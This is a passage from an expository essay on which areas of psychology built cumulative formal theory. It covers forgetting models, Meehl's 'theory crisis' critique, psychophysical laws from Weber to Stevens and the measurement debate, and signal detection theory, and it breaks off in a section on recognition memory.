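# Areas of psychology that built cumulative formal theory, and what language model research can learn from them

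## What cumulative formal theory means, and why psychology doubts it has much

Most psychology research aims to show that some condition affects what people think or do. A smaller part of the field builds formal theories, which are sets of assumptions written in mathematics or computer code that researchers use to derive or simulate predictions. A field is cumulative when its later theories keep, contain or correct the earlier ones instead of replacing them without refuting them. Few areas of psychology have a good claim to be both formal and cumulative. The usual candidates are psychophysics, signal detection theory, the Rescorla-Wagner model of learning, the drift-diffusion model of decisions, and models of working memory. Psychologists have long asked why these areas and not others are the candidates. The question also matters for language model research, where researchers have to decide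 whether to collect effects or build theories.

### Data, phenomena, effects and theories

Forgetting is a convenient example because psychologists have measured it since 1880, when Hermann Ebbinghaus completed a series of experiments on his own memory. He memorized lists of nonsense syllables, waited, and recorded how much work it took to relearn them. Murre and Dros (2015), in *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus' Forgetting Curve*, illustrate his measure, savings, with simple numbers. If a list takes 25 repetitions to learn and 20 to relearn a day later, the learner has saved 5 of the 25, or 20%.

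The counts of 25 and 20 are data, the raw record of one experiment. A phenomenon is a stable regularity in the world that data give evidence for. In this case, the phenomenon is that retention falls steeply at first and then more and more slowly. An effect is less specific. It is a difference between conditions, and researchers usually report only its direction and size. "People remember less after a day than after 20 minutes" is an effect, and almost any falling curve would produce it.

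Ebbinghaus fitted equations to his results on forgetting, using a power function in 1880 and a logarithmic one in 1885. The power function has been a common choice since then. In it, the proportion retained after time t is proportional to t^−α, so with α = 0.5, retention halves whenever the delay quadruples. This is a statistical model, which summarizes the data in one or two numbers without describing any process in memory. Later researchers compared 105 functions on 210 data sets. Georgiou, Katkov and Tsodyks (2021), in *Retroactive interference model of forgetting*, doubt that such comparisons do much to identify a mechanism.

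They start from a mechanism instead. Suppose that one new memory arrives at each time step and that each memory has some importance, a random draw from a fixed distribution. A new memory erases every older one that is less important. A memory then survives t steps only if it is the most important of t + 1 memories, namely itself and the t that came later. Each of them is equally likely to be the most important, so the probability of survival is

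R(t) = 1/(t + 1).

Half of all memories survive one later arrival, and one in ten survive nine. It also follows that a memory that has already lasted t steps has a 1/(t + 2) chance of disappearing at the next, so old memories are safer than new ones. The model has no free parameter to adjust these results. It is very small, but it is a formal theory because the curve follows from its assumptions.

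It also implies that the number of stored memories grows only with the logarithm of the number acquired. After 100 million steps (several years, at one memory a second), a person would have fewer than twenty memories left, which is absurd. Georgiou and colleagues attribute this to the assumption that importance has a single scale. In their revised model, each memory has a separate importance on each of n scales, and a new memory erases an old one only if it exceeds it on all of them. With two scales, a memory's chance of surviving nine later ones rises from 0.10 to about 0.29. With five, the store holds tens of thousands of memories after 100 million steps. When n is 1, the revised model is identical to the original.

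To test the revised model, the experimenters showed 471 people a stream of 500 words and asked them at intervals which of two words had appeared earlier. To predict accuracy, they had to assume that people answer correctly if the word is still in memory and otherwise guess, which makes expected accuracy R + (1 − R)/2. This auxiliary assumption is about the task, not about forgetting, and the prediction depends on it as much as on the theory. The five-scale version agreed with the results of the 197 participants who made no mistakes on words from two positions back. This is modest support, because the comparison leaves out more than half of the participants and the data also guided the choice of five scales.

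### Meehl's complaint and the "theory crisis"

Psychologists have long suspected that most of their theories never go through even this much derivation, failure and repair. The standard statement of this doubt is Paul Meehl's *Theoretical Risks and Tabular Asterisks* (1978), which discusses "soft" areas of psychology such as clinical, social and personality psychology. Meehl argued that in the developed sciences, a theory either becomes part of accepted knowledge or is abandoned when the evidence contradicts it. In soft psychology, he argued, neither happens. Researchers greet a theory with enthusiasm and apply it widely, but then some get negative results, defenders add ad hoc excuses, and people eventually lose interest and study something else.

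One of Meehl's examples was "level of aspiration", the standard of performance that people set themselves. When he was a student, around 1940, journals published many papers on it. By the 1970s, textbooks gave it a sentence or two or left it out, although nobody had refuted it. Another example was the "risky shift", the claim that groups take more risks than individuals do. A reviewer of 196 papers on it from the 1960s concluded that they cast doubt on the claim they were meant to explain, and that researchers still did not know how real groups compare with individuals.

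Meehl acknowledged that the human mind is hard to study and listed 20 reasons why. But he laid much of the blame on the habit of testing theories by checking whether a difference is statistically significant. Two groups of people almost always differ at least slightly, so a theory that predicts only "some difference" runs little risk of being wrong. He compared such a theory to a theory of climate that predicts more rain in April than in May. A theory that correctly predicted the inches of rain on particular days would deserve much more attention.

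The 1978 article offers rather weak evidence. Meehl relied on his own reading and memory, and some of his forecasts were wrong. He expected attachment theory and dissonance theory to fade like the rest, but psychologists still teach both, though that doesn't show that anyone has built on them in the way he asked for. *A decade of theory as reflected in Psychological Science (2009–2019)* provides more systematic evidence from 2,225 articles in one leading journal. They mention 359 theories, most of them only once, and just 15.33% of the articles explicitly claim to test a prediction derived from a theory. Counting explicit claims will miss papers that use a formal model without saying so, but a literature with that many theories mentioned only once seems unlikely to be accumulating them. Meehl (1990) restated the complaint and conceded "certain striking exceptions", which he thought easy to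 account for.

After psychologists found that many published results did not replicate, the complaint returned under the name "theory crisis". A Mind Hacks blog post, *After the methods crisis, the theory crisis* (2018), had already used the phrase, but Oberauer and Lewandowsky (2019) popularized it in *Addressing the theory crisis in psychology*. They argued, partly with a probability calculation, that poor replication has theoretical as well as statistical causes. Many theories imply only that some kind of effect exists somewhere, so a researcher who fails to find it learns nothing about the theory and moves on to another experiment.

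Critics disagree about what causes psychology's theory crisis. *Psychology's Theory Crisis, and why formal modelling cannot solve it* (Oude Maatman, 2025) notes that some blame weak tests and others a preoccupation with effects at the expense of understanding, but most recommend formal modelling as the solution. Oude Maatman does not believe it will work. *The Theory Crisis in Psychology* (Eronen and Bringmann, 2021) argues that many areas have too few robust phenomena to constrain a theory, and that putting poorly defined concepts into equations leaves them poorly defined. If this is right, the mathematics in the successful areas may be a result of favourable conditions rather than the reason for their success.

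### Four tests of accumulation

Deciding between these views takes some way of telling whether an area has accumulated theory at all. Four tests are useful:

1. A core equation survives in later work, where researchers still derive predictions from it.
2. Successor models contain the earlier model as a special case.
3. Parameters, the quantities that researchers estimate from data to stand for particular processes, keep their meaning across tasks and laboratories.
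4. When a prediction fails, researchers can trace the failure to a particular assumption.

None of these signs is sufficient alone. Psychologists can keep using an equation out of habit. Eronen and Bringmann say this of the Rescorla-Wagner model, which is still used for its past successes despite known failures. A stronger sign is that a new model contains the earlier one, as the forgetting model with n scales does, because it then keeps whatever the original explained. But anyone can make a model more general by adding a parameter, so the addition should also yield predictions that the old model did not.

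The requirement on parameters is probably the hardest to meet. Luce (1997), in *Several Unresolved Conceptual Problems of Mathematical Psychology*, remarked that if psychologists understood their parameters, they could estimate them in one experiment and use the values in another, and that this often fails even in simple cases. His example was d′, the measure of sensitivity in signal detection theory, whose value from a task with two stimuli does not directly predict performance in the same task with more. This standard is strict, because a parameter can keep its meaning while its value changes, provided the value changes for the reasons the theory gives. Psychologists therefore also check for selective influence, where a manipulation aimed at one process changes only the parameter for that process. The meaning of n in the forgetting model is still unsettled. *Forgetting dynamics for items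 of different categories*, a follow-up paper, suggests two distinct interpretations of the scales, which might be different meanings of a word or different perceptual aspects of it, such as sight and sound.

Tracing failures runs into a problem of logic that Meehl set out in 1978. A theory T never implies an observation O by itself. It does so only together with auxiliary assumptions A and the assumption that the conditions C of the experiment held:

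(T and A and C) → O.

If O does not occur, at least one of the three is false, but logic alone cannot show which. Suppose a psychologist tests whether social fear alters perception, picks shy participants with a questionnaire, has an assistant intimidate them, and finds nothing. The theory may be wrong, but it may also be that the questionnaire does not measure shyness or that the assistant was not intimidating. The problem is milder in physics, because the theory of an instrument such as a cyclotron is largely part of the physics under study and has strong support of its own. A formal theory helps by listing its internal assumptions separately, so that researchers can change one and derive the consequences again. It does not stop a defender from blaming an unknown outside factor, which Oude Maatman calls the rejection of the "ceteris paribus" clause. A theory passes this test only if further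 evidence can check the suspect assumption.

Large, much-cited literatures and replicable effects can also be mistaken for cumulative theory. The risky shift, for example, was the subject of 196 papers in a decade. As examples of replicable effects, Eronen and Bringmann cite the mere-exposure effect, which is the tendency to prefer familiar things, and cognitive biases such as confirmation bias. They regard these effects as robust and worth knowing about, but the theories that explain the biases are far more controversial than the biases themselves. Similarly, Murre and Dros repeated Ebbinghaus's forgetting experiment about 130 years later, with one subject and about 70 hours of learning, and obtained much the same curve, but the mechanism of forgetting is still disputed.

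Good fit to data, the most tempting of the three because it involves equations, does not by itself identify a mechanism, since quite different mechanisms can produce the same curve. Georgiou and colleagues report that Kahana and Adler had earlier derived a curve that approaches 1/t from memories that decay at different rates without interfering with one another. Averaging can also make the curve misleading. If each person forgets exponentially but at a different rate, the average over people can look like a power function even though no individual's forgetting follows one.

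### The candidates

Mathematics entered psychology early, with Gustav Fechner's *Elements of Psychophysics* in 1860, but mathematical psychology as an organised field dates from the 1950s. William Estes was one of its founders. The Association for Psychological Science's *In Remembrance of William K. Estes* credits him with reviving the learning theorist Clark Hull's earlier mathematical ambitions. Estes recalls in the Society for Mathematical Psychology's *History* that the field's North American members could almost be counted on one hand in the early 1950s, and that there were more than ten times as many by 1960. They met in summers at Stanford, started the *Journal of Mathematical Psychology* in 1964, held a first general meeting in 1968 and incorporated a society in 1977. But Luce, another founder, wrote in 1997 that psychologists respected the field without making it part of their everyday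 work, and that most American departments had at most one mathematical psychologist, usually there to teach statistics.

The five candidates all come from this tradition or related ones. Psychophysics relates the physical magnitude of a stimulus, such as a weight or a light, to what people can detect, tell apart or report. Signal detection theory separates how well an observer can distinguish two kinds of event from how willing the observer is to say one of them occurred. In the Rescorla-Wagner model, an animal or person learns in proportion to the difference between the outcome that occurred and the outcome expected from all the cues present. The drift-diffusion model explains both what a person chooses and how long the choice takes as the result of noisy evidence accumulating to a boundary. Models of working memory concern how people keep a small amount of information available for a few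 seconds while they use it.

They are the usual candidates because each has equations or simulations that researchers have used, criticised and revised over decades. Luce supports part of the list. In an article otherwise about his disappointments, he saw "a good deal of cumulative progress", including in psychophysical modelling and theories of response times. He did not name learning. He had once expected models of learning to dominate the field, and thought they had stalled because people differ so much and because an experimenter cannot erase what someone has learned and run the process again. He thought animals in controlled apparatus might be an exception, and the Rescorla-Wagner model began with experiments of that kind. He did not name working memory either. It is the least obvious of the five, since researchers have not settled on one of several rival models, and the strongest case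 for accumulation rests on the findings that all of them have to explain.

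## Psychophysics: laws relating stimulus to sensation

Psychophysics is the oldest of the five candidates. Researchers can measure a weight with a scale or a light with a photometer, but they have no such instrument for sensations, and most of the field's arguments come from that difference.

### Thresholds and Weber's law

The absolute threshold is the weakest stimulus that a person can detect. The difference threshold, or just-noticeable difference, is the smallest change that a person can detect. Responses near either threshold vary from trial to trial, so neither is a sharp boundary. For example, someone who compares a 100 g weight with a slightly heavier one will judge correctly on some trials and wrongly on others. The psychometric function relates the probability of a response (here, "the second is heavier") to a measured property of the stimulus (here, the second weight). Its curve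 passes through 50% where the weights are equal and rises toward 100%. Researchers pick a point on the curve by convention, often 75%, and treat the corresponding difference as just noticeable. A person's willingness to report a faint stimulus also shifts the absolute threshold, a problem that signal detection theory later addressed.

Gustav Fechner gave the curve the shape of a cumulative normal distribution, Φ. In the notation of Dzhafarov and Colonius (2011), in *The Fechnerian Idea*, the probability that a person judges b to be greater than a is

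P = Φ[h(a) × (b − a)],

where h(a) is the person's sensitivity at a. Suppose that someone comparing 100 g with 102 g is right 75% of the time. The formula then gives about 63% for 101 g and 91% for 104 g. A researcher who used 84% as the cut-off would report a just-noticeable difference of about 3 g instead of 2 g, from the same person and the same curve.

Ernst Weber, a physiologist who worked with weights and drawn lines, found that the just-noticeable difference ΔI grows in proportion to the stimulus I:

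ΔI/I = k.

The constant k is the Weber fraction. If k is 0.02, a 100 g weight needs another 2 g before the change is noticeable, and a 1,000 g weight needs another 20 g.

### Fechner's law

Weber did not derive anything further from this regularity. Fechner used it in a theory of how strong sensations are, which textbooks usually present with one extra assumption: every just-noticeable difference is an equal unit of sensation. Measuring a sensation then becomes a matter of counting steps. Each step multiplies the stimulus by 1 + k, so the number of steps n from a starting intensity I₀ up to I is

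n = ln(I/I₀) / ln(1 + k).

When I₀ is the absolute threshold, this is Fechner's law, in which sensation grows with the logarithm of the stimulus. If k = 0.02, there are about 35 noticeable steps between 100 g and 200 g (ln 2/ln 1.02 = 35.0), and the same number between 1,000 g and 2,000 g. The theory therefore implies that adding 1,000 g to 1,000 g increases the sensation of weight as much as adding 100 g to 100 g.

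Weber's law does not require equally detectable differences to feel equally large. The threshold experiments behind it show only which differences people can detect.

Critics also attacked Fechner's mathematics. The familiar derivation replaces finite steps with infinitely small ones, and in 1886 the physicist Elsas pointed out that the result contradicts the assumption of equal units. With k = 0.02, a step is ln(1.02)/0.02 = 0.99 units instead of 1. Fechner answered that the Weber fraction has to be small, and here the discrepancy is only 1%. Dzhafarov and Colonius defend Fechner more fully. They point to a forgotten derivation in the *Elements of Psychophysics* that does not use just-noticeable differences. It assumes that the felt difference between two stimuli depends only on their ratio, and that felt differences add up, so that the difference from a to b plus the difference from b to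 c equals the difference from a to c. Only a logarithm satisfies both conditions. The derivation is sound, but it still starts from an assumption about sensation that cannot be tested by measuring thresholds.

In their view, the lasting part of Fechner's theory is a method more general than the logarithmic law. A researcher measures sensitivity at every intensity and adds it up over the interval between two stimuli with intensities a and b. If sensitivity falls as 1/I, as in Weber's law, the total is logarithmic. If it falls more slowly, as 1/I^α with α below 1, the total is a difference between two powers, b^(1−α) − a^(1−α). Fechner discussed this alternative in 1877, so he had a way to continue if Weber's law turned out to be wrong.

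### Stevens's power law

In the 1950s, S. S. Stevens tried asking people directly how strong their sensations were. In magnitude estimation, an experimenter presents lights or tones of different intensities, and participants give each one a number in proportion to how strong it seems. The average numbers fit a power function,

S = aI^b,

where a sets the scale and the exponent b depends on the kind of stimulus. Zhou, Duong and Simoncelli (2024), in *A unified framework for perceived magnitude and discriminability of sensory stimuli*, give exponents from 0.33, for the brightness of a small target, to 3.5, for electric shocks to the fingertips. Doubling the intensity therefore makes the light seem about 1.26 times as bright and the shock about 11 times as strong. For line length, the exponent is 1, according to RIT's *Stevens' Power Law*, and a line twice as long looks twice as long.

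Stevens considered this a refutation of Fechner. Under Fechner's law, doubling a stimulus adds a fixed amount to the sensation, while under Stevens's law it multiplies the sensation by a fixed factor. The laws also differ on whether just-noticeable differences are equal units of sensation. If perceived length is proportional to actual length and Weber's law holds, the just-noticeable difference at 1,000 mm is ten times as large in sensation as the one at 100 mm.

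### Attempts to reconcile the two laws

The numbers people give in magnitude estimation may be misleading. Krueger (1989), in *Reconciling Fechner and Stevens*, observed that magnitude estimation typically gives exponents about twice as large as those from category scales, on which people sort stimuli into a few ordered classes. Krueger attributed the excess to people spreading their numbers too widely. The paper's proposed single law keeps Fechner's assumption that just-noticeable differences are equal steps in sensation but drops the assumption that Weber's law holds exactly. Adding up the steps then gives roughly a power function.

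Zhou and colleagues reconcile the laws differently, by separating the average internal response to a stimulus from the noise around it. A person can detect a change when it shifts the average response by enough to stand out from the noise. If μ(s) is the average response to stimulus s, μ′(s) its slope and σ(s) the standard deviation of the noise, then sensitivity is

D(s) = μ′(s)/σ(s).

Weber's law requires D to be proportional to 1/s, and many combinations of μ and σ satisfy this. Fechner's explanation was a logarithmic response with constant noise, but a response proportional to the stimulus also works if the noise is proportional to the stimulus too. Threshold experiments alone therefore cannot identify the internal response, so Zhou and colleagues also assume that people's average ratings measure μ. If μ follows a power law and thresholds follow Weber's law, the equation implies that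 the noise grows in proportion to the average response, whatever the power law's exponent.

With an exponent of 0.5, a stimulus of 100 gives an average response of 10, and one of 10,000 gives 100. Raising each stimulus by 2% raises the response by about 0.1 for the weak stimulus and 1.0 for the strong one. The two changes are equally easy to detect because the noise is also ten times as large for the strong stimulus.

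The theory also makes the new prediction that the spread of ratings should be proportional to their average. Zhou and colleagues cite earlier studies that found this, including one by Green and Luce on the loudness of tones. Fechner's logarithm still has a role in the theory as the total sensitivity between two stimuli, and it seems to fit experiments where people compare large differences instead of rating single stimuli. Zhou and colleagues say this last part still needs testing.

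### Where Weber's law fails

Weber's law holds best for moderate intensities. Near the absolute threshold, the Weber fraction rises steeply, so people need a proportionally larger change. The usual repair is to add a constant η to the stimulus:

ΔI = k(I + η).

*Psychophysical laws as reflection of mental space properties* (2018) interprets η as sensory noise, which is present even without a stimulus. If η were 10 g in the weights example, the smallest noticeable increase to a 1,000 g weight would be 20.2 g instead of 20 g, but for a 5 g weight it would be 0.3 g, or 6% instead of 2%. Adding η also fixes a problem in Fechner's law, whose logarithm goes to minus infinity as the stimulus goes to zero.

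Pure tones show a different failure, known as the "near miss" to Weber's law. McGill and Goldberg studied it in 1968, and *On Iverson's law of similarity* (2024) builds on literature that still includes it. As a tone gets more intense, the Weber fraction keeps falling slightly instead of levelling off. If ΔI grows as I^0.9, roughly the usual finding, each tenfold increase in intensity lowers the fraction by about a fifth. The drop is easy to miss over a small range, but over a millionfold range the fraction falls to a quarter of its original value.

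A general formula covers both failures:

D(s) = w/(s + d)^β.

Here w sets overall sensitivity, d matters mainly for weak stimuli, and β allows for departures like the near miss. Weber's law is the special case with d = 0 and β = 1. Zhou and colleagues fitted the formula to existing thresholds for sweetness, saltiness, the loudness of noise and of a tone, and visual contrast. They then combined it with a model of noise based on recordings from neurons to derive predicted ratings. The predictions agreed well with people's actual ratings for all five.

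The agreement is a little less impressive than it sounds, because they fitted three further quantities (a noise parameter, a constant of integration and a scale factor) to the ratings themselves. They also found no systematic pattern in the parameters across the five attributes. Having the same people do both tasks would be a stronger test. *An internal representation of contrast based on magnitude estimation compatible with discrimination*, a conference abstract, describes such an experiment on contrast, but with only five participants.

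### Why the law might hold

These formulas describe thresholds but don't explain why Weber's law should be even approximately true. *Statistical mechanical foundation of Weber-Fechner laws* (2020) notes that no explanation from more elementary physics is widely accepted. The efficient-coding account starts from the limits of the nervous system and the stimuli it usually receives.

A nerve cell can fire only so fast, and its firing is noisy, so it can distinguish only a limited number of intensities. Devoting much of its range to intensities that almost never occur would waste capacity. If the noise is constant, the cell transmits the most information when it uses all its response levels equally often. For this, its response curve must be steepest where stimuli are most common, with

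μ′(s) proportional to p(s),

where p(s) is the frequency of intensity s in the environment. Now suppose that p(s) is proportional to 1/s, so that intensities between 1 and 2 are as common as those between 10 and 20. The slope of the response is then also proportional to 1/s, which makes the response logarithmic and gives Weber's law.

This account is appealing because it also predicts that Weber's law should fail wherever the frequencies depart from 1/s. But researchers have to measure those frequencies in the environment, since inferring them from the thresholds would make the explanation circular. The simple version also assumes constant noise, which Zhou and colleagues reject for stimuli that follow a power law. More general versions avoid this conflict by matching frequency to sensitivity, μ′/σ, instead of to the slope μ′ alone. Zhou and colleagues suggest only that the response and its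 noise may have adapted together to transmit information efficiently.

### Is sensation a quantity at all?

All of this takes for granted that sensations have amounts that numbers can represent. The physiologist Johannes von Kries denied it in 1882, arguing that it means nothing to call one sensation ten times as intense as another. Michell (1997), in *Quantitative science and the definition of measurement in psychology*, developed the objection into an argument about the whole discipline:

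1. To measure something is to estimate the ratio between an amount of it and a unit, as when a table is 2.5 times as long as a metre.
2. Such ratios exist only if the attribute has additive structure. A larger amount must consist of a smaller amount plus a difference, and the parts must add up in the same way whatever their order.
3. Whether an attribute has this structure is an empirical question. People can often put things in order without there being any fact about how much they differ.
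4. Fechner and his successors assumed that sensation has this structure and went straight to inventing procedures that produce numbers.
5. Psychologists have therefore not shown that those procedures measure sensation.

Fechner would have rejected the fourth premise, because he thought counting equal steps was measurement. Michell answers that equal steps from A to B and from B to C do not imply that A and C differ by twice as much, unless differences in sensation add. He describes a test of additivity that a listener's judgments could fail. Suppose a listener judges the difference in loudness between tones A and B to equal that between D and E, and the difference between B and C to equal that between E and F. If loudness differences add, as distances along a ruler do, the listener should also judge the difference between A and C to equal that between D and F.

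Michell also proposes a reason psychologists neglected the question. In 1940, a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science reported on whether sensations could be measured, and its members from outside psychology concluded that psychophysical methods did not measure them. Six years later, Stevens redefined measurement as assigning numerals to objects or events according to a rule, a definition that almost any procedure satisfies. Michell checked 44 psychology books and found that 39 gave a definition of this form.

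This argument leaves open the possibility that sensation is a quantity. Günter Trendler is more pessimistic and argues that conjoint measurement is useless in practice. Luce and John Tukey showed in 1964 how this method can test for additive structure from the way two factors combine in their effect on a third variable, without physically joining amounts together. According to the abstract reproduced in *Controversies in the theory of measurement in mathematical psychology* (2019), the problem is that researchers cannot determine the relevant magnitudes without using other quantities that they can already measure. Michell disagrees, maintaining in *Conjoint measurement underdone* (2019) that the method can test whether psychological attributes are quantitative. Markus and Borsboom (2012), in *The cat came back*, criticise an earlier argument of Trendler's for confusing what must be true for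 measurement to work with what researchers must know. A commenter on *Controversies* adds that if measurement required equal states always to give equal readings, physicists could not measure anything either.

The more convincing reply from mathematical psychologists is experimental. In 1996, Louis Narens worked out which conditions people's judgments must satisfy for Stevens's method to work. The first, commutativity, requires that making a tone twice as loud and then three times as loud lead to the same intensity as tripling first and then doubling. Together with some technical assumptions, this implies that a ratio scale of loudness exists. The second, multiplicativity, requires that doubling and then tripling lead to the same intensity as a single adjustment to "six times as loud". Researchers can take people's numbers literally only if both conditions hold.

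Ellermeier and Faulhammer (2000) had ten listeners make these adjustments repeatedly, starting from quieter and louder tones. Commutativity held in 17 of 19 tests, but multiplicativity failed in 16 of those 17. Doubling and then tripling the loudness typically produced a level about 5 decibels above the one listeners chose for "six times as loud", and higher even than the one they chose for "seven times". Ellermeier, Kattner and Raum (2021), in *Cross-modal commutativity of magnitude productions of loudness and brightness*, then asked 20 people to match multiples across the senses, for example by making a sound three times as loud as a light was bright. Commutativity failed in 7 of 40 tests and multiplicativity in 17.

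These results partly answer Michell, since the judgments could have violated commutativity and mostly did not. But they also raise a problem for Stevens. If "six" does not mean six, his exponents partly describe how people use numbers, as Krueger suspected. The same problem affects Zhou and colleagues, who treat average ratings as a direct reading of the internal response. The objection does not apply to Weber's law, because the law relates physical intensities to the proportions of people's responses and would hold even if sensations had no amounts.

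### Applying the four tests

The core equation has survived. Zhou and colleagues were still deriving results from Weber's law more than 160 years after Fechner did, and other researchers have looked for the law in new places, including language models. Later theories in psychophysics also contain earlier ones as special cases. The general threshold formula reduces to Weber's law, and the newer theory of sensitivity reduces to Fechner's when noise is constant. The extra parameters d and β mostly improve the fit, but the separation of response from noise is justified because it predicted how much ratings should vary.

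The parameters have a weaker record. A Weber fraction depends on the cut-off the researcher chooses, although a stated convention solves this problem. Stevens's exponents are less stable. In Ellermeier and Faulhammer's experiment, the exponent for loudness was 0.76 when listeners started from a 40-decibel tone and 1.35 when they started from 55 decibels. Luce found that parameters rarely transfer between experiments, but *The nature of correlation perception in scatterplots* reports a case where one did. The paper estimates the same parameter from how well people tell correlations apart and from how strong they say the correlations are. For one type of plot, both methods gave 0.94.

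Researchers have been slow to trace failed predictions to particular assumptions. When ratings contradicted Fechner's law, Stevens blamed the assumption of equal units, Krueger blamed Weber's law and people's use of numbers, and Zhou and colleagues blamed the assumption of constant noise. Ratings and thresholds alone could not show which assumption was wrong, because some pattern of noise will reconcile almost any pair of curves, so researchers needed separate evidence, such as the spread of repeated ratings. The tests of Narens's conditions came closest to isolating a false assumption. Listeners who passed the test of commutativity but failed the test of multiplicativity were judging loudness consistently without using numbers as multipliers.

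## Signal detection theory: separating ability from willingness to respond

A listener who reports a faint tone may have good hearing or may just tend to say "yes" when unsure, and an absolute threshold reflects both. Signal detection theory separates them using trials with no tone. Someone who also says "yes" on many of those trials is willing to say it on weak evidence, however good their hearing is.

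### Two distributions and a criterion

The theory starts from the hit rate H, which is how often the observer says "yes" when there is a signal, and the false-alarm rate F, which is how often the observer says "yes" when there is none. Both depend on the strength of the observer's evidence on each trial, which nobody can observe directly. This strength varies at random even when the stimulus stays the same, because the nervous system is noisy. In the simplest version of the theory, evidence on trials with and without a signal follows two normal distributions with the same standard deviation, and the one for signals has the higher mean. The distributions overlap, so a moderate amount of evidence could come from either kind of trial. The observer therefore sets a criterion and says "yes" whenever the evidence exceeds it.

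To recover the distributions from the proportions, researchers use z(p), the point on a standard normal distribution that has a proportion p of the distribution below it. For example, z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)].

Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the two means in standard deviations. The criterion's location, c, is its distance from the midpoint between the means, positive for cautious observers and negative for lenient ones.

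Suppose a cautious observer has a hit rate of 0.69 and a false-alarm rate of 0.07, while a lenient observer has rates of 0.93 and 0.31. For the cautious observer, z(0.69) = 0.496 and z(0.07) = −1.476, so d′ = 1.97 and c = 0.49. For the lenient one, z(0.93) = 1.476 and z(0.31) = −0.496, so d′ is again 1.97, but c = −0.49. The lenient observer catches many more signals without being any better at telling signals from noise.

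Percentage correct can make a difference in willingness to respond look like a difference in ability. *Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026, Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science) compares two people who try to recognise faces they have studied among new ones. One has a hit rate of 0.84 and a false-alarm rate of 0.16, and is right 84% of the time. The other has rates of 0.98 and 0.50, and is right 74% of the time. Their d′ is about the same, at roughly 2, and the second person scores lower because they are more willing to call a face studied. Wixted also argues that every measure of accuracy implies a theory of how people decide, including measures that researchers choose in order to avoid having a theory.

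The best criterion is sometimes away from the midpoint. If all errors are equally bad and only one trial in four has a signal, an observer does best by saying "yes" only when the evidence is at least three times as likely to come from a signal as from noise. With equal spreads, this means setting c to (ln 3)/d′, or 0.56 when d′ is 1.97. The cautious observer's 0.49 would be close to ideal there, but too strict if signals were more common.

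If an observer's sensitivity stays fixed while the criterion moves, the hit rate and false-alarm rate rise and fall together. Plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate gives the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC curve. The cautious and lenient observers lie on the same curve, as does an observer with H = 0.84 and F = 0.16. The area under the curve measures sensitivity independently of the criterion. It also equals the proportion of correct answers when the observer sees a signal and a non-signal together and has to pick the signal. For this curve, that proportion is about 92%.

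### From radar to the laboratory

Fechner's work already contained much of this. He had attributed errors in comparing weights to normally distributed noise, and in 1927 Louis Thurstone extended the idea to attributes with no physical scale, such as preferences between two products. Both asked people to compare two things, so neither model needed a criterion for saying "yes" to a single item.

Psychology took the criterion from engineering. Radar operators had to decide whether a faint trace on a screen was an aircraft, and the statistical theory of such decisions weighed missed aircraft against false alarms. *Psychophysical Methods And Signal Detection* traces psychology's version to this work, particularly a 1954 paper by Peterson, Birdsall and Fox. Acoustics Today's *History of Psychoacoustics* (2015) places the key people at the University of Michigan's Electronic Defense Group. Two of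 them, Tanner and Swets, brought the theory to psychologists in *A decision-making theory of visual detection* (1954), which dealt with detecting a light against a uniform background. *The human use of information*, which they published in an engineering journal the same year, reported two experiments in which observers tended toward the behaviour that maximises expected gain. David Green and John Swets's 1966 book, *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics*, became the standard text.

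People disagree about who deserves credit for signal detection theory. The Association for Psychological Science's *John Swets* calls Swets its "intellectual father". Link's *Rediscovering the Past* (1994) credits Fechner, whose theory of detection "vanished" until others revived it and added response bias. If Link is right, psychologists lost the theory for decades, which is odd for a supposedly cumulative field.

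### Evidence against a sharp threshold

The older view was that a stimulus either crosses a sensory threshold or leaves no trace. In its simplest form, a signal crosses the threshold with probability p and noise never does. All false alarms are then guesses, and the same rate of guessing turns some of the undetected signals into hits. The US National Academies give the resulting equation:

H = p + (1 − p)F.

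This ROC is a straight line. If it passes through the cautious observer's hit rate of 0.69 and false-alarm rate of 0.07, then p is 0.67. If that observer becomes less cautious and F rises to 0.31, the threshold theory predicts a hit rate of 0.77, much lower than the 0.93 that signal detection theory predicts.

Experimenters can trace the curve by changing the payoffs between blocks of trials, but asking people how confident they are is quicker. "Definitely yes" corresponds to a strict criterion and "probably yes" to a looser one, so a six-point scale gives five points on the curve from a single session. Swets (1986), in *Form of Empirical ROCs in Discrimination and Diagnostic Tasks*, collected such curves from studies of vision, memory for words and smells, pigeons pecking at coloured lights, and several applied fields. He plotted them on axes of z(F) and z(H), where signal detection theory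 predicts a straight line and the main threshold models predict a bend. The lines were straight, and Swets knew of no measured ROC with a different form. However, he judged the fit partly by eye and did not test each curve statistically against each threshold model.

The same curves contradicted the simplest version of signal detection theory, which assumes that the noise and signal distributions have equal standard deviations. The slope on z axes, s, is the standard deviation of the noise distribution divided by that of the signal distribution, so this version predicts a slope of 1. The slopes Swets collected mostly ranged from 0.5 to 1.5. For four people detecting flashes of light, the slopes were between 0.71 and 0.89, so these observers' evidence varied more when there was a flash.

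The unequal-variance model allows for this. It matters in practice because d′ then depends on the criterion, which is exactly what it is supposed not to do. If s is 0.7 and the means lie two noise standard deviations apart, d′ comes out as 1.84 for a strict criterion (F = 0.07) and 1.55 for a lenient one (F = 0.31). The usual replacement is

d_a = √[2/(1 + s²)] × [z(H) − s·z(F)],

which gives 1.62 for both. When s is 1, it is identical to d′.

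Swets acknowledged a problem with this repair. When the spreads are unequal, extremely weak evidence can favour a signal, because the wider distribution extends further in both directions. An ideal observer would then say "yes" to the weakest evidence, which nobody supposes people do. Swets thought such cases were too rare to matter much.

Psychologists have been slow to teach signal detection theory. *A Shared Intuitive (Mis)understanding of Psychophysical Law* (2023) quotes several textbooks that still say some differences are too small to perceive. In signal detection theory, no difference is too small to perceive, because even a tiny one shifts the distribution of sensory evidence and makes correct answers slightly more common.

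### Memory, radiology and eyewitnesses

The theory is not specific to the senses, and researchers soon applied it to other areas, including recognition memory. There, the signal is an item the person has studied, and the evidence is how familiar it seems. James Egan tested this in 1958 by having people study 100 words and then rate their confidence that each of 200 words had been on the list. The ROCs were straight on z axes, with slopes of 0.67 after one presentation of the list and 0.71 after two. By this measure, the familiarity of studied words varied about one and a half times as much as that of unstudied ones. A plausible reason is that people attend to some words more than others.

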